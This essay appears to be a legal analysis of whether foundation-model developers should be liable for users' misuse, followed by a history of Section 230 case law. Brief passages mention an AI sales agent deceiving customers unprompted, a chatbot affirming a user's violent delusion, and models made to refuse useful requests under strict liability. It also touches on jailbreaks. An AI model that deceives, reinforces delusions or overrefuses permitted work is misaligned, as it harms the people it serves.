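# Whether foundation model developers should be liable when others misuse their models

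## The parties, the kinds of misuse and the rules of liability

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that can be used in many products. The company that trains one rarely meets the people who use it, some of whom use it to cheat, harass or injure others. The wrongdoer is the obvious person to sue, but may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. The rules of liability for misuse determine who else, if anyone, must pay. In the United States these rules come mostly from tort law, the largely judge-made state law on compensation for wrongs other than breach of contract. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan expects tort law to remain the main check on these models until legislatures regulate them more fully.

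### From developer to victim

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe a supply chain with four positions. The developer trains the model. The deployer adapts it for a particular use, and one chain may contain several deployers. The user gives the instructions. At the far end is the recipient, who experiences the result without having had any part in producing it. When the result is a fraud or a threat, the recipient is the victim. (The EU's AI Act uses other names: its "provider" is the developer, and its "deployer" is the party called the user here.)

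Developers know their models' limits and typical failures but not how people will use the models. Deployers are often smaller and less technically capable, but they choose the setting in which harm occurs. Users know what they plan to do but may know little about the model. Reed and colleagues conclude that placing the whole burden on any one party would make it answerable for things outside its knowledge and control. They discuss regulated firms, such as banks, whose AI systems act in ways nobody wanted. Deliberate misuse is different because the user knows the whole plan and has a strong reason to hide it from the deployer and developer.

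In a hypothetical case, a small firm builds a letter-writing app on a developer's model that it pays to access over the internet. A user has the app write a series of messages about a fake investment and sends them to a pensioner, who pays him $100,000. The developer has never heard of the pensioner, and the user's requests are a few among millions. The firm is closer to the user, because it wrote the app's standing instructions and took his subscription, but it has never heard of the pensioner either.

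Misuse occurs when someone uses a model to harm another person or break the law. It differs from harm to the user, as when a chatbot encourages a teenager's suicide, and from malfunction, as when a company's AI sales agent starts deceiving customers without being told to. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes a similar official division between malicious use, where someone intends the harm, and malfunctions, where a system fails or operates outside its intended parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists phishing (fraud by deceptive message) among the crimes in which investigators have confirmed that offenders use AI.

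Some cases are hard to classify. A user who jailbreaks a model, by wording requests to get past its safeguards, is misusing it, but the safeguards have also failed. One pending lawsuit, which Ramakrishnan cites, alleges that a chatbot confirmed a man's delusion that his mother was plotting to kill him, after which he killed her. The victim was a third party, but the complaint is about what the chatbot told its user. The distinction matters because a developer's argument that someone else caused the harm is strongest when a user intended it and weakest when nobody did.

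Two defences can end a case before a court reaches the rules below. Section 230, a 1996 federal statute, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The First Amendment, which protects free speech, allows a developer to argue that courts may not hold it liable for what its model writes.

### Negligence

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. The plaintiff must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach in fact caused her injury, and that the connection between them is close enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible (proximate cause).

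The pensioner's negligence claim against the developer or the small firm would ordinarily fail for lack of a duty of care, before anyone examined the safeguards. A company owes reasonable care to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract, according to a Lawfare analysis of frontier AI developers. But this general duty concerns harm to people's bodies and property, and the duties that cover other kinds of loss are much narrower. The pensioner lost only money. Ramakrishnan illustrates the rule on such "pure economic loss" with *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), in which accountants carelessly prepared an audit report for a client, and a lender who relied on it lost money. The lender could not recover in negligence because it had no contract or other special relationship with the accountants. The pensioner has no such relationship with the developer or the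 small firm.

That looks harsh, but Ramakrishnan gives a reason not to abolish the rule for everyone who makes a fraud possible. A programmer might teach coding to a young man who later commits fraud online. Perhaps a court should hear the case if the teacher had strong and specific reason to suspect him, but a general duty not to enable other people's frauds would make such lawsuits routine.

If the messages instead lured the pensioner to an address where the user beat her, the injury would be physical, so a duty would exist by default. Judges can still make exceptions on policy grounds, and have held that car dealers need not find out whether their customers have valid driving licences. But Florida's Supreme Court decided in *United States v. Stevens* (2008) that a holder of anthrax must guard against its theft and criminal use. Given these decisions, a court seems more likely to impose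 a duty on the developer of a model that can help design a pathogen than on the developer of one that writes letters.

To decide on breach, a jury compares what the defendant did with what a reasonably careful person would have done. A common shorthand is that a precaution was due if

P × L > B

where P is the probability of the harm, L its size and B the burden of preventing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fraud filter would remove a 2% yearly chance of a $100,000 loss. The expected saving is $2,000 a year, so leaving the filter out is careless if it costs $500 and reasonable if it costs $5,000. The burden includes the honest letters that the filter would block. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that scholars dispute the formula, and points to something more practical: the industry already has emerging standards for risk analysis, outside audits and red-teaming (deliberate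 attempts to make a model misbehave), which give courts a baseline.

To establish factual cause, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the careless part of the defendant's conduct, not just that the app contributed to it. If the developer skipped a round of safety tests, the plaintiff has to show that those tests would have led it to block the messages or withhold the model. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that the opacity of AI models may make this difficult to prove. Ramakrishnan replies that judges have long relaxed the requirement where it would defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. In cases about missing warnings, for example, they have let juries presume that the plaintiff would have heeded one. Ramakrishnan seems to describe the case law correctly, but this approach leaves a good deal to the individual judge.

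Most people's first intuition is to blame only the criminal. *Negligence Liability for Crimes and Intentional Torts Committed by Others* reports the same reaction among first-year law students. The intuition enters the law under proximate cause, as the defence of superseding cause, in which a later act, often another person's crime, ends the first party's responsibility.

The defence has a large exception for foreseeable crimes. California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (Judicial Council of California, 2025), requires the defendant to prove that the later crime happened and that the defendant neither knew nor could reasonably have foreseen that someone would be likely to exploit the situation to commit "this type of act". The instruction draws on the Restatements of Torts, influential summaries of American case law by the American Law Institute, a body of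 lawyers, judges and scholars. According to the Second Restatement, a crime does not release the defendant if its likelihood is the very thing that made the defendant careless. So if leaving out a fraud filter is careless because people will commit fraud, a fraud does not release the developer. A lower court in Colorado reasoned similarly in a rescuer's suit against a taxi company. In its view, recorded in an opinion from the Colorado Judicial Branch (2024), even a deliberate crime does not break the chain of causation if it was foreseeable and the harm fell within the risks to be expected from the defendant's conduct.

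How far the exception reaches is disputed. The notes to the California instruction include a 1993 decision under which a crime ordinarily does supersede earlier negligence, but also a 1979 decision that the old rule has lost its "dogmatic rigidity". The Third Restatement drops the word "superseding" but reaches much the same results, according to the legal textbook Open Casebook. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009), in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, think the change is a mistake. They argue that judges have long struggled to find principles for people whose only wrong was to give a second wrongdoer the opportunity to do harm, and they object that the new Restatement treats such people like anyone else whose carelessness causes injury.

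For AI developers, the defence will often depend on jailbreaks. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would allow it only where the user's attack was sophisticated, since a company could otherwise build weak safeguards and then plead that someone had got round them. The user in the example needed no sophistication. Fraud is also among the first misuses anyone would expect of a letter-writing app, so blaming the criminal is a weaker defence here than it sounds. Instead, the rule about money protects the developer from the pensioner's claim.

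### Product liability

The maker or seller of a defective product can be liable for injuries the defect causes. In some of these cases, liability is strict, meaning the plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* gives the example of a neighbour's dog that slips through a fence and damages a car. Under strict liability, the neighbour has to pay for the damage no matter how good the fence was.

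For software, the most likely claim is design defect, which in practice is close to negligence. Under a California jury instruction that Ramakrishnan reproduces, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant made or supplied the product and that its design was a substantial factor in harming her. The defendant then loses unless it proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors weigh how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what it would have cost. For the app, a safer design might be a model that refuses to promise guaranteed returns on behalf of an unnamed fund. A maker can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger it should have foreseen, but that theory fits misuse badly. A warning on the app's screen would reach the fraudster, who already knows the danger, and not the pensioner.

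Manufacturers must account for foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and another person's crime does not always relieve them of liability. In *Collins v. Navistar* (2013), which the Judicial Council of California quotes, a man threw a lump of concrete at a truck, and the plaintiffs blamed the windshield's design. The appeals court held that the jury should not have been instructed on superseding cause, because the man had not thrown the concrete to take advantage of a badly angled windshield. A developer could argue that a fraudster is different because he deliberately exploits a model's weak filter.

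The law has not settled whether software is a "product". In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims over a chatbot to go forward in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit about a boy's suicide. According to Rinkerman (2026), in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, the judge also let the plaintiff sue Google as the maker of a component. The judge was deciding only whether the complaint stated valid claims, not whether they were true. Courts have also been reluctant to hold the supplier of a sound part liable when another company builds it into a defective whole, and a developer whose model was sound could argue the same about the small firm's app. Finally, product liability, like negligence, mainly concerns injury to people and property. Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* adds harm from misrepresentations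 about a product, but the lies that cost the pensioner her money were about an investment, so she would probably lose on this theory too.

### Aiding and abetting

The user is liable for deceit, an intentional wrong for which victims can recover lost money. Someone who helps the user may share that liability. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) sets out the Second Restatement's three routes to shared liability: acting with the wrongdoer under a common design, giving substantial assistance or encouragement to the wrongdoer's breach of duty, or substantially assisting the harmful result while breaching a duty of one's own.

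For the pensioner, this is the most promising claim against the companies, because it rests on the user's fraud and so avoids the rule on pure economic loss. But courts generally require that the helper knew of the wrong, and a company that supplies the same tool to millions of people usually does not. The position changes if the pensioner's daughter sends the small firm a complaint with the messages attached and the firm leaves the account open. It might also change for the developer if its own monitoring had flagged the account and an employee had read the letters. Requiring knowledge also favors companies that do not monitor their users, since they are less likely to learn of a fraud and so less likely to be liable for it.

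### Who should pay

The dispute over what the law ought to be has produced four main answers.

Some want strict liability, under which the developer pays whether or not it was careless. Weil argues for this in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, objecting that current law requires provable negligence and greatly limits punitive damages, which are awarded to punish rather than to compensate. Weil is mainly concerned with catastrophe, not letter fraud. A narrower version would impose strict liability only for abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, and would not change the pensioner's position.

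Others would hold developers liable only when they are at fault. Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability because a developer captures only part of the good its model does but would have to pay for all of the harm, so it would make the model refuse useful requests. The subsidies Weil proposes could in principle restore the balance, but a general subsidy would leave a developer with the same reason to block any particular request that might end in a lawsuit. Ramakrishnan would still widen negligence by adding a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it. This duty plainly covers a sales agent that defrauds customers without being told to. It is less clear whether it covers a model that writes deceptive letters at a user's request, since the user planned the fraud and sent the letters.

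A third answer is immunity with conditions, or a "safe harbor". A developer that met set standards, perhaps for testing or monitoring, could not be sued over misuse that happened anyway. RAND's *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises a panel discussion whose participants proposed six policy tools, including safe harbors. If the developer in the example had met the standards, the pensioner could not recover damages from it, even by showing that a better filter was cheap and available.

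The last answer is that the user alone should pay, because a model is a tool and the person using it decides what to do with it. The example fits this view well, because the user asked for the text, read it and chose to send it. The AI researcher Andrew Ng has defended a related position, that liability should attach to particular applications and not to the underlying models. This would protect the developer from liability, but not necessarily the small firm. Ramakrishnan calls a complete exemption for developers indefensible, but does not settle how much liability for misuse they should bear. If the user alone is liable, the pensioner can recover her $100,000 only if she can find him and he still has the money.

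## Platforms and their users' posts, 1995 to 2021

Suppose the fraudster had advertised his fake investment on an online message board, where the pensioner found it. A court would probably dismiss her lawsuit against the board's owner without asking how careful the owner had been, because Section 230 gives online services a defence that most other businesses lack. Congress wrote Section 230 to fix a problem in defamation law, which covers false statements that damage someone's reputation. Courts then applied it to most of the harm that users' posts can cause.

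### Publishers and distributors

In defamation law, someone who repeats a false accusation can be as liable as the person who first made it. A newspaper is a publisher because its editors choose what to print, so it is liable for a reader's defamatory letter as if its own staff had written it. Bookshops, libraries and newsstands are distributors, and they are liable only if they knew or had reason to know about the defamatory statement.

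The rule for distributors has a constitutional basis. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the US Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that punished a bookseller for possessing an obscene book, whether or not he knew what was in it. The justices reasoned that under such a law booksellers would stock only books they had inspected, which would leave the public with fewer books.

In the 1990s two trial courts had to decide which kind of business an online service was. *Too Much Speech or Not Enough?*, a set of course readings on internet law, reproduces much of both opinions. *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991) concerned Rumorville, a daily newsletter about broadcast journalism that an outside firm wrote and uploaded to CompuServe for its subscribers. The makers of a competing service sued CompuServe because Rumorville had called theirs a "new start-up scam". CompuServe had no chance to review an issue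 before subscribers could read it. The judge compared CompuServe to a library and ruled in its favour because the plaintiffs had no evidence that it knew or should have known about the statements.

*Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995) reached the opposite result. An anonymous user of Prodigy's "Money Talk" board had accused Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage firm, of crime and fraud in connection with a share offering. Prodigy marketed itself as a family service, screened messages with software, and had "Board Leaders" who removed posts that broke its guidelines. It argued that nobody could review 60,000 messages a day by hand. The judge still held that Prodigy was a publisher, because deleting posts for offensiveness and "bad taste" was editorial control.

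Together, the two rulings made it legally riskier to moderate posts than to ignore them. A service that reviewed no posts was liable only for libels it had reason to know about, while a service that deleted some obscene posts was liable for every libel it missed. A cautious lawyer would have told a new service to leave everything up. The judge in the Prodigy case anticipated this objection and replied that customers who wanted a family service would pay enough to cover the extra legal risk. Neither ruling bound courts elsewhere, but Congress acted without waiting to see whether other judges would agree.

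### The text of Section 230

Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden proposed the provision in 1995, and it became law in 1996 as part of the Communications Decency Act, most of which aimed to keep indecent material away from children. Cox told the House that the Prodigy ruling was "backward". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024), the lawmakers who settled the final text listed overruling that decision among the provision's purposes. The provision's heading in the United States Code, *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, reflects the same concern.

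The most important sentence in Section 230, subsection (c)(1), is 26 words long. It begins "No provider or user", so it protects individuals as well as companies. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal*, the California Supreme Court applied it to a woman who had posted someone else's article on a message board.

Few cases depend on the next phrase, "of an interactive computer service", which covers any service that gives multiple users access to a server. Courts have applied it to Google, Facebook and Amazon, to companies that sell internet access, and even to employers that give their staff computer access.

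The words "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" in Section 230 forbid only one way of making an online service liable, which is to treat it as the person who made or published a statement. When Chicago tried to collect an amusement tax from the ticket resale site StubHub, a federal appeals court held that Section 230 was no defence, because the tax did not depend on who had published anything.

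Section 230(c)(1) covers only "information provided by another information content provider", so a service has no protection for its own content. An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Because partial responsibility is enough, a single post can have several providers. A website that helps a user develop an unlawful post can lose its protection for that post but keep it for the rest of the site. The statute does not define "development", and much of the later litigation has been about that word.

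Under Section 230(c)(2), a service is not liable for removing, in good faith, material that it "considers to be" obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", or for giving others the tools to filter such material. Prodigy could thus delete posts for bad taste without being liable for the deletions, and under (c)(1) it would not be treated as the publisher of the posts it left up. A service gets the protection of (c)(1) even if it does not moderate at all. In this respect Section 230 is more generous than the safe harbors proposed for AI developers, which would require a company to meet some standard first.

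One exception is that federal prosecutors can charge an online service with any federal crime. They prosecuted companies behind the classified-advertising site Backpage, for example, for conspiracy to launder money. Most courts have not let private victims use this exception to sue for damages, and it does not cover state crimes.

Intellectual property claims, such as copyright or trademark infringement, also fall outside Section 230. Appeals courts disagree about whether this exception includes state-law rights, notably the right of publicity, which lets people sue over the improper commercial use of their identity. Another exception preserves claims under wiretapping and electronic eavesdropping laws.

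In 2018 Congress added an exception that permits certain state prosecutions and federal civil suits over sex trafficking. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the west coast, read the exception narrowly in a 2022 case against Reddit. It held that the website itself must have knowingly taken part in the trafficking, so the allegation that Reddit had ignored it was not enough.

States can also enforce any law that is "consistent" with Section 230, but this exception adds little, because courts judge consistency by asking whether the law treats a service as the publisher of someone else's content. None of the exceptions would help the pensioner. A federal prosecutor could charge the board's owner if it had joined in the fraud, but the pensioner's own claim for damages would ordinarily arise under state law, and Section 230 would apply to it.

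### *Zeran* and liability after notice

The statute plainly reversed the Prodigy decision, but was less clear about what should happen when a service knew about a harmful post and left it up, as a bookseller might keep selling a book after learning it was libellous.

On April 25, 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, an unknown person advertised T-shirts with offensive slogans about the attack on a bulletin board run by America Online (AOL). The advertisement listed "Ken" as the contact and gave a phone number belonging to Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with it. Zeran used that number for his business and could not change it. He called AOL the same day, and an employee promised to remove the post, but new ones appeared. By April 30 he was receiving an abusive call about every two minutes. An Oklahoma City radio announcer then read the advertisement on air and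 urged listeners to call, and death threats followed. Zeran never sued the person who wrote the posts. He maintained that AOL's poor records made it impossible to identify that person.

Zeran argued that Section 230 protected only publishers, and that AOL was a distributor he had notified about the posts. The Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, rejected this argument. In *Zeran v. America Online*, Chief Judge Wilkinson (1997) reasoned that nobody can be liable for defamation without publishing something, so a distributor is a type of publisher held to a more lenient standard. Once AOL received a complaint, it had to decide whether to keep or remove the post, which is a publisher's decision. Section 230 therefore barred any lawsuit over a publisher's "traditional editorial functions", which include deciding whether to publish, postpone, change or remove content.

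Wilkinson also thought that liability after notice would defeat the purpose of the statute. A service would have to investigate each complaint quickly and make a legal judgment about it. Since it could be liable for leaving a post up but not for taking it down, it would tend to remove whatever anyone complained about. People could then silence their critics simply by complaining. Services would also have a reason not to screen posts, because screening would give them knowledge that plaintiffs could use against them. Aiding and abetting liability also requires knowledge, so it creates the same bad incentive.

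The Prodigy case illustrates Wilkinson's worry about complaints. Stratton Oakmont's founder, Jordan Belfort, later pleaded guilty to securities fraud. If Prodigy had deleted accusations whenever the firm objected, it might have removed a useful warning to investors.

But the ruling was hard on Zeran. Wilkinson pointed out that the original wrongdoer remained liable, which is little help to a victim who cannot identify the wrongdoer. The pensioner would be in a similar position. If her daughter sent the message board proof of the fraud and the board ignored it, ordinary tort law might then allow a claim against the board for aiding and abetting. Under *Zeran*, Section 230 would probably defeat that claim, because the claim would still hold the board liable for failing to remove a user's post.

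Courts now usually ask three questions when a defendant relies on Section 230(c)(1):

- Is the defendant a provider or user of an interactive computer service?
- Does the claim treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the information?
- Did another information content provider supply the information?

The defence fails unless the answer to every question is yes, in which case the lawsuit usually ends before the expense of a trial. One study that the Congressional Research Service cites found that almost all federal decisions on Section 230 up to September 2009 came before trial.

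### Did *Zeran* go too far?

Every federal appeals court to consider the question has followed *Zeran* in refusing to hold services liable as distributors. Justice Clarence Thomas (2020) wrote the best-known criticism in a statement issued when the Supreme Court declined to hear *Malwarebytes, Inc. v. Enigma Software Grp. USA, LLC*, a dispute between two software companies. The statement is not precedent, but many plaintiffs have since adopted its alternative reading.

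Thomas thinks the statute protects a service only when it unknowingly leaves up illegal content or takes content down in good faith, not when it distributes content it knows is illegal.

He gives three reasons from the text. First, the same Act made it a crime to knowingly display obscene material to children, even when someone else had created it, and allowed civil suits to enforce that rule. It would be odd for Congress to create this kind of distributor liability in one section and silently abolish distributor liability in another. Second, the Prodigy decision, which Congress had in mind, used "publisher" and "distributor" as separate terms, yet Section 230 mentions only the publisher. Third, if Congress had wanted to give complete immunity, it could have written that no provider "shall be held liable" for other people's content, words it used in the next subsection.

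Critics also attacked Wilkinson's account of the statute's purpose. FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL* called it ironic that Wilkinson had found a broad goal of promoting free speech in an Act that Congress had designed to encourage screening of adult content. *Interpreting the ambiguities of Section 230* (Rozenshtein, 2023) likewise argues that many of the dominant interpretations differ substantially from what Congress intended.

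The law professor Eugene Volokh defends the broad reading in Reason's *Justice Thomas Writes in Favor of a Narrow Reading*. He calls Thomas's analysis forceful, but considers the courts' approach defensible as a reading of the statute and better as policy. Eric Goldman, another law professor, calls Thomas's statement "procedurally troubling and substantively wrong" in *Justice Thomas Writes a Misguided Anti-Section 230 Statement*. He objects partly because Thomas wrote without hearing full argument on these issues, as Thomas acknowledges.

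The textual argument is fairly close. Thomas concedes that a leading treatise calls distributors "secondary publishers", which is roughly what Wilkinson said, but his point about "held liable" is hard to answer. Wilkinson's prediction that notices would create an "impossible burden" looks weaker. Copyright law provides a partial test, because copyright claims fall outside Section 230, and since 1998 a separate federal statute has protected hosts that remove infringing material after a complaint. Services that host users' posts have survived under that system, but it gives them a reason to remove material before checking whether a complaint is valid, as Wilkinson feared.

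Courts still follow *Zeran*. In *Henderson v. Source for Public Data* (2022), the Fourth Circuit, which had decided *Zeran*, limited the defence to claims that depend on something improper in the content, but it did not change the rule on distributors. Several courts elsewhere have declined to adopt even that limit.

### When a service helps to create the content

The definition of information content provider limits the protection, since a service that helps to develop unlawful content is responsible for it. But almost every website helps its users to some extent, if only by giving them a box to type in. Courts therefore use the material contribution test from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008).

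Roommates.com matched people who had rooms with people who wanted them. It required new users to say what sex and sexual orientation they would accept in a roommate and how many children the roommate could have, then displayed the answers in searchable profiles. Two housing agencies sued under the Fair Housing Act, which prohibits housing advertisements that express a preference based on characteristics such as sex or family status.

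The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect the company for the questionnaire, which it had written, or for users' answers, which it had helped to develop by making the questions compulsory. Section 230 did protect the company for the "Additional Comments" section of the profiles, where users could write whatever they liked. Chief Judge Alex Kozinski explained that a website helps to develop unlawful content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". He contrasted this with "neutral tools", such as a search engine that filters results only by criteria its users choose.

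*FTC v. Accusearch* (2009) extended the test. Accusearch ran a website that sold people's telephone records, which it bought from outside researchers, and it argued that it had added nothing to the records. The Tenth Circuit held that a service is responsible for content if it "specifically encourages development of what is offensive" about it. Because federal law generally forbids disclosing such records, the court considered their exposure to the public offensive, and Accusearch had requested and paid for that exposure. Accusearch therefore lost its protection, even though it had written none of the content.

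The defendant in *Jones v. Dirty World* (2014) did much more, but won. TheDirty.com invited the public to send in gossip, and its operator chose which submissions to publish and added his own remarks. Sarah Jones, a teacher and professional football cheerleader, sued over anonymous posts about her sex life, and a jury awarded her $338,000. The Sixth Circuit threw out the award, holding that encouraging gossip, selecting it and commenting on it did not materially contribute to what made the posts defamatory. The court reasoned that if encouragement were enough, the exception would leave little of the protection in place. Thomas finds this unconvincing because he doubts that anyone can edit a statement, comment on it and feature it prominently without helping to develop it even "in part".

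*Goddard v. Google* (2009), a trial court decision from California, concerned Google's Keyword Tool, which suggested search terms to advertisers. An advertiser who entered "ringtone" might get the suggestion "free ringtone". Jenna Goddard alleged that some of these advertisers were signing people up for paid phone services without their proper consent, and that Google knew this. The judge held that the tool was neutral, even if Google knew about the fraud, because advertisers could ignore its suggestions and decided for themselves what their advertisements would contain.

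A better explanation for these results is whether someone could do what the company asked and still obey the law. The amount of work the company did cannot explain them, because the operator of TheDirty.com did more to the posts than Accusearch did to the phone records. A researcher could not supply Accusearch with confidential phone records for public sale without exposing them, which is what made them unlawful. Roommates.com required statements about sex and children, and on the agencies' theory those statements were the violation. But a person could send TheDirty.com a true story, and an honest advertiser could offer a ringtone that was really free. A North Carolina appeals court similarly asked whether a website's actions "essentially ensure the creation of unlawful content".

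Few plaintiffs get past this test. In one exception, *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), a California appeals court held that Facebook had materially contributed to allegedly discriminatory advertisements, partly because its tools required advertisers to choose the age and gender of their audience.

An obvious weakness of the neutral tool idea is that a company can call its tool neutral even when it knows criminals are using it. *Goddard* would also have been a harder case if Google's software had written the whole advertisement. If an advertiser had asked for something to attract teenagers, and the software had produced "free ringtones, no charge ever" for a service that cost $10 a month, Google could not so easily have said that someone else wrote the false words.

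A platform that loses Section 230's protection can still win the lawsuit. Four years after the Roommates.com decision, the Ninth Circuit held that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to the choice of a roommate, so the company won. In *As Expected, Malwarebytes Defeats Enigma’s Lawsuit Without Section 230’s Help*, Goldman lists the case among several in which plaintiffs got around Section 230 but had weak underlying claims.

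### When the claim is about design

Plaintiffs can also argue that the company itself did wrong by selling a badly designed product, and that they are suing over that rather than over the content of users' posts.

The argument failed in *Doe v. MySpace* (2008). A girl met an older teenager through MySpace, and he later sexually assaulted her. She claimed that the site had neglected basic safety measures to keep predators from contacting children. The Fifth Circuit held that her claim was "merely another way" of suing MySpace for publishing the messages she and the teenager exchanged.

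Matthew Herrick also lost his case against Grindr, a dating app. According to Herrick, an ex-boyfriend set up fake profiles in his name and used them to send more than a thousand men to his home and workplace expecting sex. Some profiles told the men that he wanted to act out rape fantasies. Herrick reported the abuse to Grindr over 100 times. He sued for negligence and product liability, arguing that the app was defective because it lacked features that would have stopped the abuse. In *Herrick v. Grindr* (2019), the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of these claims. It reasoned that the missing features mattered only because they might have blocked or removed the ex-boyfriend's profiles, and that deciding whether to do so is a publisher's job.

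In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) the danger came from a feature built by Snap, the company behind Snapchat. The app's speed filter let users record how fast they were travelling and add the figure to a photo or video. Three young men in Wisconsin died when their car left the road at more than 100 miles an hour, shortly after one of them had opened the filter. Their parents alleged that many users believed Snapchat would reward them for reaching 100, and that Snap knew or should have known this. The trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230, and Thomas used that ruling as an example of excessive immunity. The Ninth Circuit reversed the ruling seven months after his statement.

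The Ninth Circuit reasoned that the parents were suing Snap as a product manufacturer. Snap could have met its alleged duty by redesigning or removing the filter, without altering or monitoring users' posts. The claim would have been the same if the young men had never sent a picture to anyone, but Herrick's injury could not have happened without the profiles his ex-boyfriend wrote.

Using the word "design" in a complaint is therefore not enough to avoid Section 230, because courts look at what the company would have had to do differently. The same reasoning explains *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit allowed a woman to sue a networking site for failing to warn her that two men were using it to find rape victims. The company had allegedly learned about the men from an outside source, and it could have posted a warning without reviewing or removing any user's content.

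Some safety features are difficult to classify on this approach. MySpace could have checked its users' ages without reading their messages, yet the Fifth Circuit treated the claim as being about publishing. Thomas would have allowed more of these lawsuits, including Herrick's, because in his view the plaintiffs were complaining about the companies' own misconduct. Volokh disagrees and argues that a publisher's work has always included choosing how to organise a newspaper and which features to put in it.

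The parents in *Lemmon* still had to prove that the filter was defective and had caused the crash. Goldman expected them to lose, pointing to *Maynard v. Snapchat*, an almost identical lawsuit that had failed in Georgia. A driver using the speed filter had hit another car and badly injured a man inside it. But in 2022 the Georgia Supreme Court revived the lawsuit and held that a manufacturer's duty to design its product with reasonable care can extend to injuries from a third party's foreseeable misuse of it. The decision matters for misuse generally because the injured man was not the one using the app.

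Two questions from these cases have shaped later disputes: whether the user or the company created the content, and whether the claim concerns that content or the product's design. Recommendation algorithms make the question about design harder, because the company builds the software but users write the posts it promotes. Foundation models also make it harder to say who created the content, because the user supplies the request and the model supplies most of the words.

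## Recommendation algorithms and the platform's own conduct, 2016 to 2026

Suppose the message board's software had tracked what the pensioner read and placed the fraudster's advertisement at the top of her screen because she often looked at pages about retirement savings. The fraudster still wrote the advertisement, but the board's owner, through its software, chose to show it to her when she hadn't searched for it. Since 2016, plaintiffs have argued that this kind of choice is the platform's own conduct. Judges still disagree about whether it is anything more than publishing.

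### *Force* and *Dyroff*

In July 2016, victims of Hamas attacks in Israel and relatives of the dead sued Facebook under the Anti-Terrorism Act, a federal law that lets Americans injured by international terrorism claim damages. They alleged that Facebook let Hamas leaders openly keep pages and that its algorithms delivered Hamas posts to the attackers. They also alleged that Facebook suggested new friends and groups to users based on shared interests, which could include terrorism.

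The Second Circuit ruled for Facebook in *Force v. Facebook, Inc.* (2019), with Chief Judge Robert Katzmann dissenting in part. The majority argued mainly that publishers have always brought writers and readers together. It reasoned that a website that puts a post on its homepage in effect recommends it, and that websites have long chosen what to show people by their location or language. Facebook's software made more and closer matches, but the majority did not believe Congress meant to withdraw protection from publishers who became "especially adept" at publishing. It also held that Facebook had not helped to develop the posts, because the algorithms did not alter them and applied the same criteria to any subject, "whether it concerns soccer, Picasso, or plumbers".

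Katzmann compared Facebook's suggestions to phone calls from an acquaintance who has read all of an author's work. The acquaintance says the author would get along with another writer, whose work he has also read in full, and passes on her contact details and a link to her writings. He calls three more times that week to recommend other writers. Katzmann thought nobody would call the acquaintance the publisher of those writers' work. In his view, Facebook was likewise sending its own message, that a particular user would like a particular person or group. He argued that it was also building networks of people, which goes well beyond an editor's traditional job, and that it could have met its alleged duty by turning off the suggestions, without changing anyone's posts.

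The dissent is narrower than later citations suggest. In a footnote, Katzmann accepted that Section 230 would still protect Facebook's newsfeed, its advertising software and probably its video recommendations. On that view, the message board in the example would probably keep its protection, because it only showed the pensioner an advertisement. His distinction between these features and group suggestions is hard to defend, because if suggesting a group conveys "you will like this" to a user, so does putting a post at the top of her screen.

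The Ninth Circuit reached the same result as the *Force* majority a few weeks later, in *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*. Wesley Greer had used a website called Experience Project to ask where he could buy heroin. The site used machine-learning software to recommend discussion groups to its users, and it emailed them when someone replied. Greer bought heroin from a man he met there, and the fentanyl in it killed him. The court held that recommendations and notifications were only tools for passing on what other people wrote.

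### Knowledge, intent and the general service

The Supreme Court agreed to hear two cases about the Islamic State in October 2022. As Fortune (2022) reported, the family of Nohemi Gonzalez, who died in an attack on a Paris bistro, sued Google, alleging that YouTube's algorithms recommended the group's videos to the viewers most likely to be interested in them. In the other case, relatives of Nawras Alassaf, one of 39 people killed at an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google.

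In May 2023, the Supreme Court avoided deciding in *Gonzalez v. Google* whether Section 230 protects recommendations. In a short unsigned opinion, it said that the family's complaint seemed to have little chance whatever Section 230 meant, because of the ruling it had just made in the Istanbul case. The Ninth Circuit had followed *Dyroff* and ruled for Google, although two of the panel's three judges thought that Section 230 should not protect recommendations. Brookings' *The Supreme Court and social media platform liability* had called it highly likely that the justices would narrow the statute. At the hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 might not cover text written by AI.

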